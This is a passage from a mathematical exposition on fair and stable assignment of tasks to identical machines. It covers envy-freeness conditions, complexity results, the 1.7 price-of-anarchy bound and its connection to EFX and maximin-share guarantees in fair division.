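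| Strong monotonicity | If p < p′, then L < L′ | Owners of larger tasks pay more |
| Weak monotonicity | If p < p′, then L ≤ L′ | Owners of larger tasks pay at least as much |

### Why full envy-freeness usually fails

Full envy-freeness applies to each pair of owners in both directions, so every owner must face exactly the same amount of other people's work. Call this amount b. An owner of a task of size p then pays b + p, which means that all tasks on a machine have the same size and that a machine with tasks of size p holds b/p + 1 of them. From this, Lee and colleagues derive three requirements:

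- b is a multiple of every task size.
- For each size p, the number of tasks of that size is a multiple of b/p + 1.
- The groups formed in this way fit on the available machines.

If even one task has a size that no other task shares, the second requirement forces b to be 0. Every task then needs its own machine, so full envy-freeness is impossible when there are more tasks than machines.

Three tasks of size 3 and four of size 2 satisfy the requirements on three machines, with b = 6. The 3s share one machine, the 2s share another, and the loads are 9 and 8. But the third machine is idle, and the owner of a 3 could move there and face a load of 3 instead of 9. An envy-free assignment that uses every machine is always stable. The owner of a task of size p faces a load of b + p, and every other machine has a load above b, so moving the task would leave its owner with a load above b + p.

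One could also define envy without letting the replacement change the load. In *Fair Congested Assignment Problem*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2023) call an assignment competitive if nobody would prefer another post at its current congestion, or an empty post with only themselves on it. They designed this for posts that people value differently, such as schools. On identical machines it is very demanding, because any machine busier than the least loaded one can hold only a single task, since anyone sharing it would prefer the lower load. They include empty posts because crowding everyone onto one post would otherwise be free of envy, even though it may be the worst possible assignment for all of them. Several conditions in the table above have the same loophole.

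### Whose envy matters

Lee and colleagues consider full envy-freeness too rigid because owners congest machines to different degrees. They treat an owner's envy as justified only if the envied owner has a larger task. The owner of a small task adds little to their neighbours' costs, so they can fairly complain if they bear more of other people's work than an owner who adds a lot. The owner of a large task has a weaker complaint against the owner of a small one, because much of their cost comes from their own task. This reasoning is persuasive if owners choose how much work to submit, but less so if task size reflects a need they cannot reduce.

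Weak ordered envy-freeness has a simple meaning in terms of costs. Rearranging its formula gives L′ − L ≥ p′ − p. If two owners use different machines, the one with the larger task must pay more, and the gap in cost must be at least the gap in size. The conditions are related as follows:

- Full envy-freeness implies equality, weak ordered envy-freeness and strong monotonicity.
- Weak ordered envy-freeness implies weak monotonicity, and so does strong monotonicity.
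- Weak ordered envy-freeness does not imply strong monotonicity, because owners of different-sized tasks may share a machine and pay the same.

Neither weak ordered envy-freeness nor either form of monotonicity protects owners of equal tasks from unequal treatment. The coordinator has to add equality to prevent this. Lee and colleagues call weak ordered envy-freeness with equality *ordered envy-freeness*, and weak monotonicity with equality *monotonicity*.

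Their instance has two machines and tasks of sizes 5, 4, 4 and 1. The longest-first algorithm puts the 5 with the 1 and the two 4s together, for loads of 6 and 8. This assignment is stable and treats the 4s equally, but each owner of a 4 faces 4 units of other people's work while the owner of the 5 faces only 1. Putting the 5 with one 4, and the other 4 with the 1, gives loads of 9 and 5. This assignment is also stable, and nobody envies the owner of a larger task. However, it treats the owners of the 4s unequally, since one is on the machine with load 9 and the other is on the machine with load 5.

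### When stability and freedom from envy conflict

Sometimes no stable assignment avoids even the envy of larger tasks. The smallest example in Lee and colleagues has tasks of sizes 3, 2 and 2 on two machines. Apart from swapping the machines or the two 2s, there are only three assignments:

| Tasks on each machine | Loads | Stable | Equality | Weak ordered envy-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 2, 2 | 3, 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
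| 3, 2 / 2 | 5, 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3, 2, 2 / none | 7, 0 | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose one machine has a task of size 3 and another has two tasks of size 2, and each owner wants the load on their own machine to be as low as possible. The owners of the 2s have a load of 4 and stay where they are, because moving would raise it to 5. But either of them would have a load of only 2 if they swapped places with the owner of the 3, so they envy that owner. Pairing the 3 with a 2 removes this envy but gives that machine a load of 5, and the owner of that 2 then moves to the other machine, where the load becomes 4. A coordinator therefore has to choose between the first assignment, which owners of small tasks may resent, and the second, which an owner will abandon. The first also has the lowest possible maximum load, the highest possible minimum load and the load ratio closest to 1.

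### Searching through consecutive blocks

Weak ordered envy-freeness restricts assignments so much that a coordinator can quickly search for one that satisfies it. If machine A has a smaller task and machine B has a larger one, the condition requires B to have the higher load. No other pair can then have its larger task on A, because that would require A to have the higher load. Every task on the busier machine is therefore at least as large as every task on the other.

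So if the coordinator lines up the tasks from largest to smallest, each machine takes a consecutive block. Lee and colleagues call such an assignment *contiguous*. To find one, the coordinator only has to decide where to cut the line. With 50 tasks and ten machines, there are about two billion ways to make the cuts without leaving a machine idle, compared with 10⁵⁰ assignments in all.

Their *Sequential Contiguous Assignment* algorithm avoids trying all the cuts:

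1. Sort the tasks from largest to smallest.
2. Give the first machine a block from the front of the line, with a length set by a rule that depends on the required conditions.
3. Give the next machine a block from what remains, allowing it no more load than the previous machine, and continue in the same way.
4. Report that no suitable assignment exists if the rule finds no valid length or if tasks remain after the last machine.
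5. For some conditions, test the finished assignment before returning it.

To achieve weak ordered envy-freeness with a largest load of at most t, the coordinator gives the first machine as many tasks as fit within t. Each later machine gets as many as it can without causing envy, which means that its load without its smallest task must not exceed the previous machine's load without its largest task. Checking neighbouring machines is enough, because the amounts of other people's work then never increase from one machine to the next. Giving the early machines long blocks of tasks uses few machines and leaves more room for later blocks.

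If the coordinator also wants stability, long blocks may leave a machine so empty that owners move to it. The algorithm then looks for a block that satisfies

**block without its smallest task ≤ average load of the remaining machines ≤ whole block.**

The left-hand inequality is necessary because the owner of the smallest task in the block must not want to move to the least loaded machine, whose load is at most the average. The right-hand inequality is necessary because later machines cannot have higher loads. At most one length satisfies both. If two did, the longer block without its smallest task would still contain the shorter block, but the average load of the remaining machines would be below the shorter block's load, violating the left-hand inequality. The algorithm therefore has only one candidate assignment to test.

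For sizes 5, 4, 4 and 1, the first machine cannot take only the 5, because the second would then have a load of 9. If the first takes 5 and 4, the second has a load of 5, which works because 5 ≤ 5 ≤ 9. For sizes 3, 2 and 2, if the first machine takes only the 3, the second has a load of 4, which is more than the first machine's 3. If the first takes 3 and 2, the second has a load of 2, which is below the minimum of 3. The algorithm then stops and reports that there is no solution.

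In examples A and B, the candidate reaches the final test but fails it. In example A the candidate puts 8 and 8 on the first machine, 8 and 4 on the second, and 4, 4, 1 and 1 on the third. Its loads of 16, 12 and 10 are stable, but the owner of a 1 envies the owner of the 8 on the second machine, because the 1 shares its machine with 9 units of other people's work and the 8 with only 4. In example B the candidate puts 13 and 9 on the first machine, 9 and 6 on the second, and 6 and 6 on the third, giving loads of 22, 15 and 12. Nobody envies the owner of a larger task, but the candidate is unstable because the owner of the 9 on the first machine could reduce their load from 22 to 21 by moving to the third.

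Example B also shows that Lee and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the stability test need only check the owner of the largest task on each machine. None of those owners, including the owner of the 13, has a reason to move, so this shortcut would accept an unstable assignment. The owner to check is the one with the smallest task, as in the quick test of stability. The procedure they print gives the right answer because it tests every owner.

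Strong monotonicity also leads to consecutive blocks, and it requires all tasks on a machine to have the same size, because owners who share a machine face the same load. No assignment can satisfy it if there are more distinct sizes than machines.

### Which conditions are easy to satisfy

The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for n tasks. "Unique" means all solutions are the same except for machine names and swaps between equal tasks. The last two columns give upper bounds on the running time, up to a constant factor, or show that the problem is NP-complete.

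| Conditions | Always possible | Unique if possible | Finding any solution | Keeping the largest load within a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Yes | No | n log n | NP-complete |
| Equality | Yes | No | n | NP-complete |
| Stability and equality | No | No | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Full envy-freeness | No | No | n√n | n√n |
| Full envy-freeness and stability | No | Yes | n√n | n√n |
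| Weak ordered envy-freeness | Yes | No | n | n log n |
| Weak ordered envy-freeness and equality | Yes | No | n | n² |
| Weak ordered envy-freeness and stability, with or without equality | No | Yes | n log n | n log n |
| Strong monotonicity, with or without equality | No | No | n log n | n log n |
| Strong monotonicity and stability, with or without equality | No | Yes | n log n | n log n |
| Weak monotonicity, with or without equality | Yes | No | n | NP-complete |
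| Weak monotonicity and stability, with or without equality | No | No | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The December 2025 version of Lee and colleagues' paper lists strong monotonicity as always possible; the May 2026 conference version corrects this. Every "yes" in the second column, except the one for stability alone, depends on putting all tasks on one machine. That is useless in practice, so a coordinator should focus more on the combinations that include stability and on the last column.

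The NP-complete entries follow from a reduction from Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let the numbers add up to S. Turn each into a task of that size, add two tasks of size S + 1, and use two machines. A stable assignment with equality then exists exactly when the numbers can be split evenly:

- If an even split exists, give each machine one large task and half of the small ones. Both loads are equal, so nobody wants to move and equal tasks cost the same.
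- If the two large tasks shared a machine, its load would be at least 2S + 2 and the other load at most S. The owner of a large task would pay at most 2S + 1 after moving, so this assignment is unstable.
- The large tasks must therefore be on different machines. Equality forces the two loads to be the same, and the small tasks on each machine then form an even split.

For example, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 become tasks of sizes 3, 2, 1, 7 and 7. Putting one 7 with the 3 and the other with the 2 and the 1 gives two loads of 10. The proof also works for weak monotonicity with stability. If the loads differed, the owner of some small task on the busier machine would be worse off than the owner of the large task on the other machine.

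Lee and colleagues prove the hardness results for the case where the largest load is limited by setting the limit at 3S/2 + 1, which only an even split can meet. The reduction is from Partition, which is easy when the numbers are small, so it does not rule out fast methods for two machines and tasks whose sizes are small whole numbers.

This reduction cannot work for weak ordered envy-freeness because the assignments that make the problem hard are exactly the ones the condition forbids. An even split puts small and large tasks on different machines with equal loads, but the condition requires the larger task to be on a machine with a higher load.

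A coordinator can find a stable assignment quickly, but adding weak monotonicity makes the problem NP-complete. Replacing weak monotonicity with the stricter weak ordered envy-freeness makes it easy again. With tasks of sizes 4, 3, 2 and 1 on two machines, weak monotonicity allows one machine to take 4 and 1 and the other 3 and 2, so each has a load of 5. Tasks on a machine need not be consecutive in size, so a search for the best assignment has to consider arbitrary combinations. Weak ordered envy-freeness allows only blocks of consecutive sizes. Requiring stability as well leaves only one candidate, which often fails.

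Bogomolnaia and Moulin's setting has a similar pattern. *Assignments for Congestion-Averse Agents* (Chen, Guo and Wen, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a competitive assignment exists. Bogomolnaia and Moulin report that, when each person adds one unit of congestion, it is NP-complete to decide whether an assignment can be envy-free and give each of n people one of their n best combinations of post and congestion. Every competitive assignment meets both of these weaker requirements.

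### The cost in efficiency

Lee and colleagues leave open how much efficiency their conditions cost. They ask what the price of anarchy is for fair coordination and, for conditions that some assignment always meets, how far the best such assignment is from the unrestricted optimum. Small instances show that weak ordered envy-freeness can be expensive:

| Task sizes | Machines | Lowest possible largest load | Lowest with weak ordered envy-freeness |
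|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 13, 9, 9, 6, 6, 6 (example B) | 3 | 18 | 22 |
| 8, 8, 8, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 (example A) | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 2 | 11 | 20 |

In the last instance, separating the 10s leaves the 1 sharing a machine with one of them. The owner of the 1 then faces 10 units of other people's work, while the owner of the other 10 faces none. The only way to prevent this envy is to put both 10s on the same machine. If the two large tasks have size P, the smallest achievable largest load is P + 1 without the condition and 2P with it, so the ratio approaches 2 as P grows. No assignment to two machines can exceed a ratio of 2, because the total load is at most twice the optimal largest load. For two machines, weak ordered envy-freeness alone therefore gives no better worst-case guarantee than putting every task on one machine.

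An assignment that is both stable and free of envy towards larger tasks cannot be worse than the worst stable assignment, so the ordinary price of anarchy limits how far it can be from the optimum. However, such an assignment may not exist. Of the five instances above, only 5, 4, 4, 1 has one. A coordinator can run the algorithm first and, if it finds nothing, has to decide whether to tolerate some envy or enforce an assignment that owners would otherwise leave.

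*The price of envy-freeness in machine scheduling* gives exact or asymptotically tight bounds for assignments in which no machine takes more than k times as long as it would with another machine's tasks. On identical machines, this means only that the ratio between any two machines' loads is at most k. The condition does not limit how costs differ between owners of large and small tasks, so results on envy between machines do not settle the question of envy between owners.

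Lee and colleagues also leave open how best to divide owners into groups that negotiate separately. Their algorithm can quickly check what one group could agree on, but there may be too many possible groupings to check them all.

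## The smallest load when owners choose freely among identical machines

If nobody coordinates the owners, a designer must plan for the worst stable assignment they might reach. On identical machines, Chen and colleagues proved that the best possible smallest load is at most 1.7 times the smallest load of any stable assignment, and that no smaller bound holds for every instance. The price of stability is 1, meaning that some stable assignment always achieves the best possible smallest load, so any loss comes from owners settling on a worse one. The guarantee requires equal speeds and owners who each pick one machine. It fails if one machine can be twice as fast as another, and if owners choose at random, the loss can grow exponentially with the number of machines.

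### How much work one machine can hold

Suppose we divide every task size by the smallest load, so that the least busy machine has a load of 1. This changes neither the owners' choices nor the ratio between two assignments. The quick test of stability then takes a simpler form:

**An assignment is stable exactly when, for every task, the other tasks on its machine total at most 1.**

Let C be the best possible smallest load on the same scale. The stable assignment has a smallest load of 1, so C is also the factor by which it falls short of the best. In example A, the smallest load is 10 in the worst stable assignment and 12 at best, so C is 1.2.

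The test limits how much work a machine can hold. If a machine has t tasks, with t at least 2, leave out each task in turn. The remaining tasks total at most 1 each time, which gives t inequalities. Adding them up counts every task t − 1 times, so the load is at most

**t/(t − 1).**

Two tasks can therefore produce a load of 2, three tasks a load of 3/2, and ten tasks a load of 10/9. A machine with a single task can have any load, because the task's owner shares the machine with nobody.

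The loss is small when the tasks are small. By the test, no load in a stable assignment exceeds the smallest load by more than the size of one task. The best possible smallest load is at most the average load, so the smallest load in a stable assignment falls short of the best by at most the size of the largest task. The factor of 1.7 therefore matters to a designer only when some tasks are nearly as large as a machine's whole load.

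### Two to seven machines

The smallest bad instance has two machines and tasks of sizes 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2. If the two tasks of size 1 share one machine and the two of size 1/2 share the other, the loads are 2 and 1. This assignment is stable because the owner of a task of size 1 would still face a load of 2 after moving. Putting one task of each size on each machine would raise the smallest load from 1 to 3/2, so the loss is a factor of 3/2.

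No instance with two machines is worse. If the busier machine has at least two tasks, its load is at most 2, so the total load is at most 3 and C is at most 3/2. If it has only one task, the assignment is already optimal, because in any assignment the machine without that task has a load of at most 1.

Instances with more machines follow the same pattern. The good assignment gives every machine one task of each size, while the stable one mostly groups tasks of equal size.

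| Machines | Tasks | Loads in the stable assignment | Best smallest load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | two each of 1 and 1/2 | 2, 1 | 3/2 |
| 4 | four each of 1, 1/2 and 1/8 | 2, 2, 3/2, 1 | 13/8 |
| 6 | six each of 1, 1/2 and 1/6 | 2, 2, 2, 3/2, 3/2, 1 | 5/3 |

With six machines, three machines each have two tasks of size 1, two each have three tasks of size 1/2, and the last has all six tasks of size 1/6. Removing one task from any machine except the last leaves a load of exactly 1, the same as the last machine's load, so the owners of those tasks would gain nothing by moving. With four machines, the last machine has the remaining task of size 1/2 and all four tasks of size 1/8.

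Adding a machine never lowers the worst-case loss. Any instance can be extended with one machine and one task of size C that has the new machine to itself in both the stable and the optimal assignment. The stable assignment remains stable, and the ratio stays the same. The worst case for three, five or seven machines is therefore at least as bad as for two, four or six, respectively. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst cases in each pair are equally bad, so the price of anarchy is 3/2 for two or three machines, 13/8 for four or five, and 5/3 for six or seven.

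Their proof first simplifies the stable assignment in two ways, neither of which lowers C:

- If a machine other than the least busy one has a single task, remove both. In the optimal assignment, remove the machine with that task and move its other tasks elsewhere. Every remaining machine still has a load of at least C.
- If one of these machines has two tasks, enlarge both to size 1. The test shows that neither was larger than 1, and the assignment stays stable.

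Suppose that x of the m machines have two tasks each. Each of these machines has a load of 2. One other machine has a load of 1, and the rest have at least three tasks each, so their loads are at most 3/2. The total load is at most 3m/2 + x/2 − 1/2. If x is at most m/2, dividing by m gives C ≤ 7/4 − 1/(2m).

If x is larger than m/2, there are more tasks of size 1 than machines, so some machines must have two of them in any assignment. We can rearrange the optimal assignment so that no machine has more than two, since moving the extra ones off a machine with three or more still leaves it a load of 2, which is above C. At least 2x − m machines then have a load of at least 2, and the other 2m − 2x must each have a load of at least C. Comparing this with the total load gives C ≤ 7/4 − 1/(4(m − x)), which is at most 7/4 − 1/(2(m − 1)).

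Together, the two cases give a bound of 7/4 − 1/(2m) when the number of machines m is even and 7/4 − 1/(2(m − 1)) when m is odd. These formulas match the exact values for two to seven machines and never exceed 7/4. They give exactly 1.7 for ten or eleven machines and more than 1.7 for twelve or more, so proving the bound of 1.7 for every number of machines takes a finer argument.

### Why the loss never exceeds 1.7

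The proof gives each task a weight that depends only on its size and is at most the task's share of the load on its machine in the stable assignment. The shares on each machine add up to 1, so the weights there add up to at most 1. The total weight of all tasks is the same in the optimal assignment, because each weight depends only on the task's size.

To find such a weight, consider a task of size x on a machine with at least three tasks and load L. The test gives L ≤ 1 + x. It also gives L ≤ 1 + y and L ≤ 1 + z for two other tasks on the machine, of sizes y and z. Adding these last two inequalities gives 2L ≤ 2 + y + z. Since y + z is at most L − x, it follows that L ≤ 2 − x. The task's share x/L is therefore at least x/(1 + x) and at least x/(2 − x). The second bound is better when x is above 1/2. On a machine with two tasks of size 1, each has a share of exactly 1/2, so the weight must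 never exceed 1/2. This leads to the three-part function that Chen and colleagues use:

| Size x of the task | Weight w(x) |
|---|---|
| up to 1/2 | x/(1 + x) |
| from 1/2 to 2/3 | x/(2 − x) |
| from 2/3 to 1 | 1/2 |

No task is larger than 1 after the two simplifications. A task on the least busy machine cannot be larger than that machine's load, and any other task has a neighbour on its machine, for whose owner it counts as other people's work. The proof then has three steps:

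1. In the stable assignment, the weight on every machine is at most 1. On the least busy machine it is strictly less than 1, because every task there weighs less than its size and the sizes add up to 1.
2. The total weight is therefore less than m. In the optimal assignment, the same weight is spread over m machines, so at least one of them has a weight below 1.
3. Tasks with a total weight below 1 have a total size below 1.7. The machine found in step 2 has a load of at least C, so C is below 1.7.

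For the third step, Qin (2026), in *Tight Maximin Share Guarantees of EFX and PMMS*, gives a direct argument. It shows that any set of tasks with a total size of at least 1.7 has a weight of at least 1, whichever of these cases applies:

- If at least two tasks are larger than 2/3, they alone weigh 1/2 each.
- If no task is larger than 2/3, every task weighs at least two thirds of its size, and the total weight is at least 1.13.
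- If exactly one task is larger than 2/3, it weighs 1/2 and has a size of at most 1. The others have a total size of at least 0.7, so it remains to show that they weigh at least 1/2.

In the last case, we want the smallest possible weight for tasks of total size 0.7. Up to size 1/2, larger tasks weigh less per unit of size, so the lightest choice is one task of size 1/2 and one of size 1/5. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/6, for a total of 1/2. Using a task larger than 1/2 does not help. For example, tasks of sizes 0.6 and 0.1 together weigh about 0.52.

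The number 1.7 is thus the total size of the set 1, 1/2 and 1/5, which has a weight of exactly 1. The inequality in step 3 is strict, so no instance reaches the full factor of 1.7, but instances can come arbitrarily close to it.

### Instances that approach 1.7

Kleiman had proved the upper bound of 1.7 by 2011 and conjectured that it was the exact value, but had instances reaching only about 1.691. Those instances extend the six-machine instance by adding task sizes from the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/42, 1/1806 and so on, where each denominator n is followed by n(n + 1). With 42 machines and 42 tasks of each of the first four sizes, the loss is 71/42, or about 1.690. Adding more sizes barely increases the loss, because the whole sequence sums to only about 1.691.

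The proof of the upper bound suggests using task sizes 1, 1/2 and 1/5 instead. Suppose there are m tasks of each size, with m divisible by 6. Putting the 1s in pairs, the halves in threes and the fifths in sixes takes m/2 + m/3 + m/6 = m machines. But the smallest load is then 6/5 instead of 1, so the loss is only 1.7/1.2, or about 1.42. Replacing six of the fifths by sixths gives one machine a load of 1, but it also leaves six machines in the good assignment with loads of 1 + 1/2 + 1/6, which brings the ratio back to 5/3. A better ratio requires spreading this reduction in task size evenly over all the machines.

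Chen and colleagues achieve this by varying the sizes slightly. Their first instance has 18 machines. Multiplied by 60, its sizes are 60 (eighteen tasks), 31 (six), 29 (twelve), 12 (twelve) and 10 (six). One stable assignment is:

| Number of machines | Tasks on each | Load | Load without the smallest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60, 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 6 | 31, 29, 29 | 89 | 60 |
| 2 | six 12s | 72 | 60 |
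| 1 | six 10s | 60 | 50 |

No value in the last column exceeds 60, the smallest load, so no owner gains by moving. In the optimal assignment, six machines have tasks of size 60, 31 and 10, and the other twelve have tasks of size 60, 29 and 12, so every load is 101. The loss is 101/60, or about 1.683.

The next instance has 198 machines and uses more variants of the sizes near 1/2 and 1/5. Some machines in its stable assignment have one task slightly larger than 1/5 and five slightly smaller ones. The loss is 509/300, or about 1.697. In general, instance number ℓ has 2(10^ℓ − 1) machines and a loss of

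**1.7 − 1/(20(4^ℓ − 1)).**

Each instance in the family needs about ten times as many machines as the previous one, and its gap to 1.7 is less than a quarter as large.

Mixing sizes on one machine, as with 31, 29 and 29, is important here. Qin studies instances with equally many tasks of each kind, where each machine in the stable assignment has tasks of only one size. For these instances, Qin proves that the loss exceeds Kleiman's limit of 1.691 by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of machines grows.

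All of these instances depend on a very particular mix of task sizes. About half of the machines have two tasks, each as large as the whole load of the least busy machine, and the other sizes fit together almost exactly. A designer who roughly knows the task sizes can often rule out such a mix and use the bound based on the largest task instead. For a small number of machines, the exact values above are also better than 1.7.

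### First-Fit and local search

The constant 1.7 was already familiar from bin packing, where the aim is to pack items into as few bins of capacity 1 as possible. The First-Fit algorithm puts each item into the first bin with enough room and opens a new bin only if none has room. In 1971, Ullman proved that First-Fit never needs more than 3 bins beyond 1.7 times the optimal number. Dósa and Sgall (2013), in *First Fit bin packing*, removed the extra 3 bins from this bound and showed that the worst-case ratio is exactly 1.7.

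Sgall's *Online bin packing* illustrates the source of the number with a simplified instance, in which the optimal packing may fill a bin completely but First-Fit may not. Ten items of size 1/6 arrive, then ten of size 1/3, then ten of size 1/2. The optimal packing uses ten bins with one item of each size. First-Fit packs the items of size 1/6 five to a bin, those of size 1/3 two to a bin, and those of size 1/2 one to a bin, so it uses 2 + 5 + 10 = 17 bins. Small changes to the sizes turn this into a valid instance with almost the same effect.

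In Sgall's analysis, items of sizes 1/6, 1/3 and slightly more than 1/2 have weights of about 1/5, 1/2 and 1. In load balancing, tasks of sizes 1/5, 1/2 and 1 have weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The sizes in each problem are roughly the weights in the other, and both proofs end with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/5. This partly explains the coincidence, although it does not derive one theorem from the other. Sorting also helps in both problems. If items arrive in decreasing order of size, First-Fit's ratio falls to 11/9 for large instances, while the longest-first algorithm keeps the loss in the smallest load below 4/3.

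The bound of 1.7 also applies to a planner with no selfish owners. Gálvez, Soto and Verschae (2016), in *Symmetry exploitation for Online Machine Covering with Bounded Migration*, consider a planner who improves an assignment by moving one task at a time. A move counts as an improvement if it raises the smallest load, or keeps it the same and leaves fewer machines at that level. The planner runs out of improving moves at exactly those assignments that pass the stability test, so the best possible smallest load can be up to 1.7 times the one this method reaches.

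Such a planner can also swap two tasks, which selfish owners may refuse to do. In the two-machine instance, swapping a 1 with a half raises the smallest load from 1 to 3/2. The swap lowers the cost for the owner of the 1 from 2 to 3/2, but raises it for the owner of the half from 1 to 3/2.

Gálvez and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive one after another. If the planner can never move a task once it is placed, no deterministic method guarantees more than 1/m of the best smallest load on m machines. They therefore let the planner move some earlier tasks whenever a new one arrives, as long as the total size moved is at most a fixed multiple of the new task's size. A method based on the stability test then stays within a factor of 1.7 + ε of the optimum for any ε > 0, and a more elaborate method based on longest-first achieves 4/3 + ε. In both cases, a smaller ε requires more movement.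 No method that limits movement to a fixed multiple can guarantee a factor below 17/16.

### Machines as people who share goods

Fair-division theorists study how to divide indivisible goods among people. As in the Santa Claus problem, each machine can stand for a person and each task for a good. Here, everyone values a good at the size of its task. A machine's load is then the total value of that person's goods, so these people want high loads, while task owners want low ones.

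An allocation is *envy-free up to any good*, or EFX, if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own once any single good has been removed from it. For persons i and j with bundles Aᵢ and Aⱼ, and any good g in Aⱼ, the condition is

**value to i of Aᵢ ≥ value to i of Aⱼ without g.**

If everyone values the goods in the same way, we only need to check the person with the least valuable bundle. Removing any one good from any bundle must leave it worth no more than theirs. This is the same as the stability test, so an assignment on identical machines is stable exactly when the corresponding allocation is EFX.

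A person's *maximin share* is the most they can guarantee themselves by dividing all the goods into as many bundles as there are people and then taking the bundle they value least. When everyone values the goods identically, this share equals the best possible smallest load, so the theorem of Chen and colleagues guarantees everyone in an EFX allocation at least 10/17, about 59 per cent, of their maximin share.

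Qin proves that the same guarantee holds when people value goods differently. We can see why by measuring all goods by one person's values, scaled so that this person's own bundle is worth 1.

1. The EFX condition says that any other bundle, without any one of its goods, is worth at most 1.
2. Turn the goods into tasks and the bundles into machines. Some machines may now have loads below 1, because the chosen person need not have the least valuable bundle in their own eyes. Add a dummy task to each of these machines to raise its load to exactly 1.
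3. The smallest load is now 1, and the assignment passes the stability test. The dummy tasks cannot lower the best possible smallest load, so the person's maximin share is at most the price of anarchy for that number of machines.

Conversely, any stable assignment is an EFX allocation among people with identical values. For each number of people, the share that EFX guarantees is therefore exactly 1 divided by the price of anarchy, and this guarantee is no worse when people's values differ.

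Before this result, researchers in the two fields had separately found the same numbers. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2018), in *Comparing Approximate Relaxations of Envy-Freeness*, proved that EFX guarantees at least 4/7 of the maximin share and gave instances where it secures at most 0.5914. These are the reciprocals of 1.75 and 1.691, the simple upper bound and Kleiman's lower bound for load balancing. Chen and colleagues closed the gap for load balancing in 2013, but it remained open in fair division until Qin's August 2026 paper.

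Amanatidis and colleagues also show why the condition must hold for *any* good. A weaker condition, EF1, requires only that envy disappear after removing some single good, which may be the most valuable one. An allocation among n people can satisfy EF1 and still leave someone with only 1/n of their maximin share. Applying EF1 to load balancing would mean testing only the largest task on each machine instead of the smallest.

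With identical values, an EFX allocation always exists, and the longest-first algorithm finds one. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) reports that when values differ, existence is settled for three people with additive values but still open for four or more. Qin's guarantee therefore applies to any EFX allocation someone finds, but it doesn't establish that one exists.

### Rebalancing two machines at a time

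Qin also considers a stricter condition, the *pairwise maximin share*, or PMMS. An allocation satisfies PMMS if no one could do better by pooling their goods with another person's, dividing the pool into two bundles and keeping the one they value less. If all goods have positive value, every PMMS allocation is also EFX. Otherwise, someone could remove a good from another person's bundle and still envy what is left. Moving that good to their own bundle would then create two bundles that they value more than their current one.

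For a planner, this condition corresponds to being able to redistribute all the tasks on the least busy machine and any one other machine. This is much more powerful than moving a single task, and with two machines it always finds the optimum. With three machines, it can fail. Suppose the least busy machine has one task of size 1, another has two tasks of size 1, and the third has three tasks of size 1/2. The loads are 1, 2 and 3/2, and no redistribution between the least busy machine and either of the others leaves both with more than 1. Yet putting one task of each size on every machine would give three loads of 3/2.

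| People or machines | Share guaranteed by EFX | Share guaranteed by PMMS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 or 5 | 8/13 | exact value open |
| 6 or 7 | 3/5 | exact value open |
| Any number | 10/17 | 10/17 |

The advantage of PMMS over EFX disappears in the worst case because the person with least may have just one good. Suppose this good is worth 1. However it and another person's goods are divided into two bundles, one bundle does not contain it. If that bundle has all the other person's goods, the other bundle is just the single good, worth 1. If it lacks at least one of them, it is worth at most 1 by the EFX condition. Either way, one bundle is worth at most 1, so PMMS requires nothing beyond EFX.

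To use this, Qin adapts the instances of Chen and colleagues, in which the least busy machine has six tasks of size 1/6. Qin takes seven copies of an instance and, in one copy, replaces those six tasks with a single task of size 1. Each of the other six copies receives one of the displaced tasks on its least busy machine, which then has seven tasks of size 1/6. Leaving out any one of them gives a total of exactly 1, so the machine still passes the test. With 126 machines, the share is at most 60/101, or about 0.594, and larger instances approach 10/17. A planner who can only rebalance the least busy machine with one other at a time may therefore still get stuck at a loss close to 1.7. A further drawback in fair division is that some instances with additive values have no PMMS allocation, as *Pairwise Maximin Share Allocations Need Not Exist* (2026) shows.

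Qin's result also covers assignments that are only approximately stable, for instance because moving takes effort. If owners don't move as long as the other work on their machine is at most 10 per cent more than the smallest load, the bound on the loss rises by the same proportion, from 1.7 to 1.7 × 1.1 = 1.87.

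## The largest load, the load ratio and the geometric mean of costs

On identical machines, free choice can make the smallest load up to 1.7 times worse than the best possible. It can nearly double the largest load and double the load ratio, but it raises the size-weighted geometric mean of the owners' costs by at most about 6 per cent. That mean can nearly double if machines differ or if owners can use only some of them.

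### The largest load

On m identical machines, the largest load in a stable assignment is at most 2m/(m + 1) times the optimum. Chen and colleagues credit this bound to Finn and Horowitz (1979) and to Schuurman and Vredeveld (2007).

Let L be the load of the busiest machine. If this machine has only one task, the assignment is already optimal by this measure, because every assignment must put that task somewhere. Otherwise:

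1. The machine has at least two tasks, so the smallest of them has a size p of at most L/2.
2. The owner of this task would not gain by moving, so every other machine has a load of at least L − p, which is at least L/2.
3. The total load is therefore at least L + (m − 1)L/2 = (m + 1)L/2.
4. No assignment can have a largest load below the average, so the optimum is at least (m + 1)L/(2m).

Dividing L by this last quantity gives

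**largest load / optimum ≤ 2m/(m + 1) = 2 − 2/(m + 1).**

The bound is 4/3 for two machines, 3/2 for three and 8/5 for four, and it approaches 2 as the number of machines grows. Cohen, Dürr and Nguyen give the same bound in *Non-clairvoyant Scheduling Games* (2011) for machines that run their tasks in random order, as expected, since random order does not change the owners' choices.

Other values appear in the literature. *Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria* (Mamageishvili and Penna, 2015) prints the formula as 2 − 1/(m + 1). This must be a slip, because it gives 5/3 for two machines and the proof allows at most 4/3. Chen and Huang cite 3/2 for two machines, which is higher than 4/3 because it also covers owners who choose at random.

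The loss is smaller when the busiest machine has many tasks. If it has t tasks, the smallest of them is at most L/t, and the same steps show that the largest load is at most mt/(m(t − 1) + 1) times the optimum. With four machines and ten tasks on the busiest, this bound is 40/37, or about 8 per cent above the optimum. A designer can apply the bound to an existing assignment without knowing the optimum.

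### The load ratio

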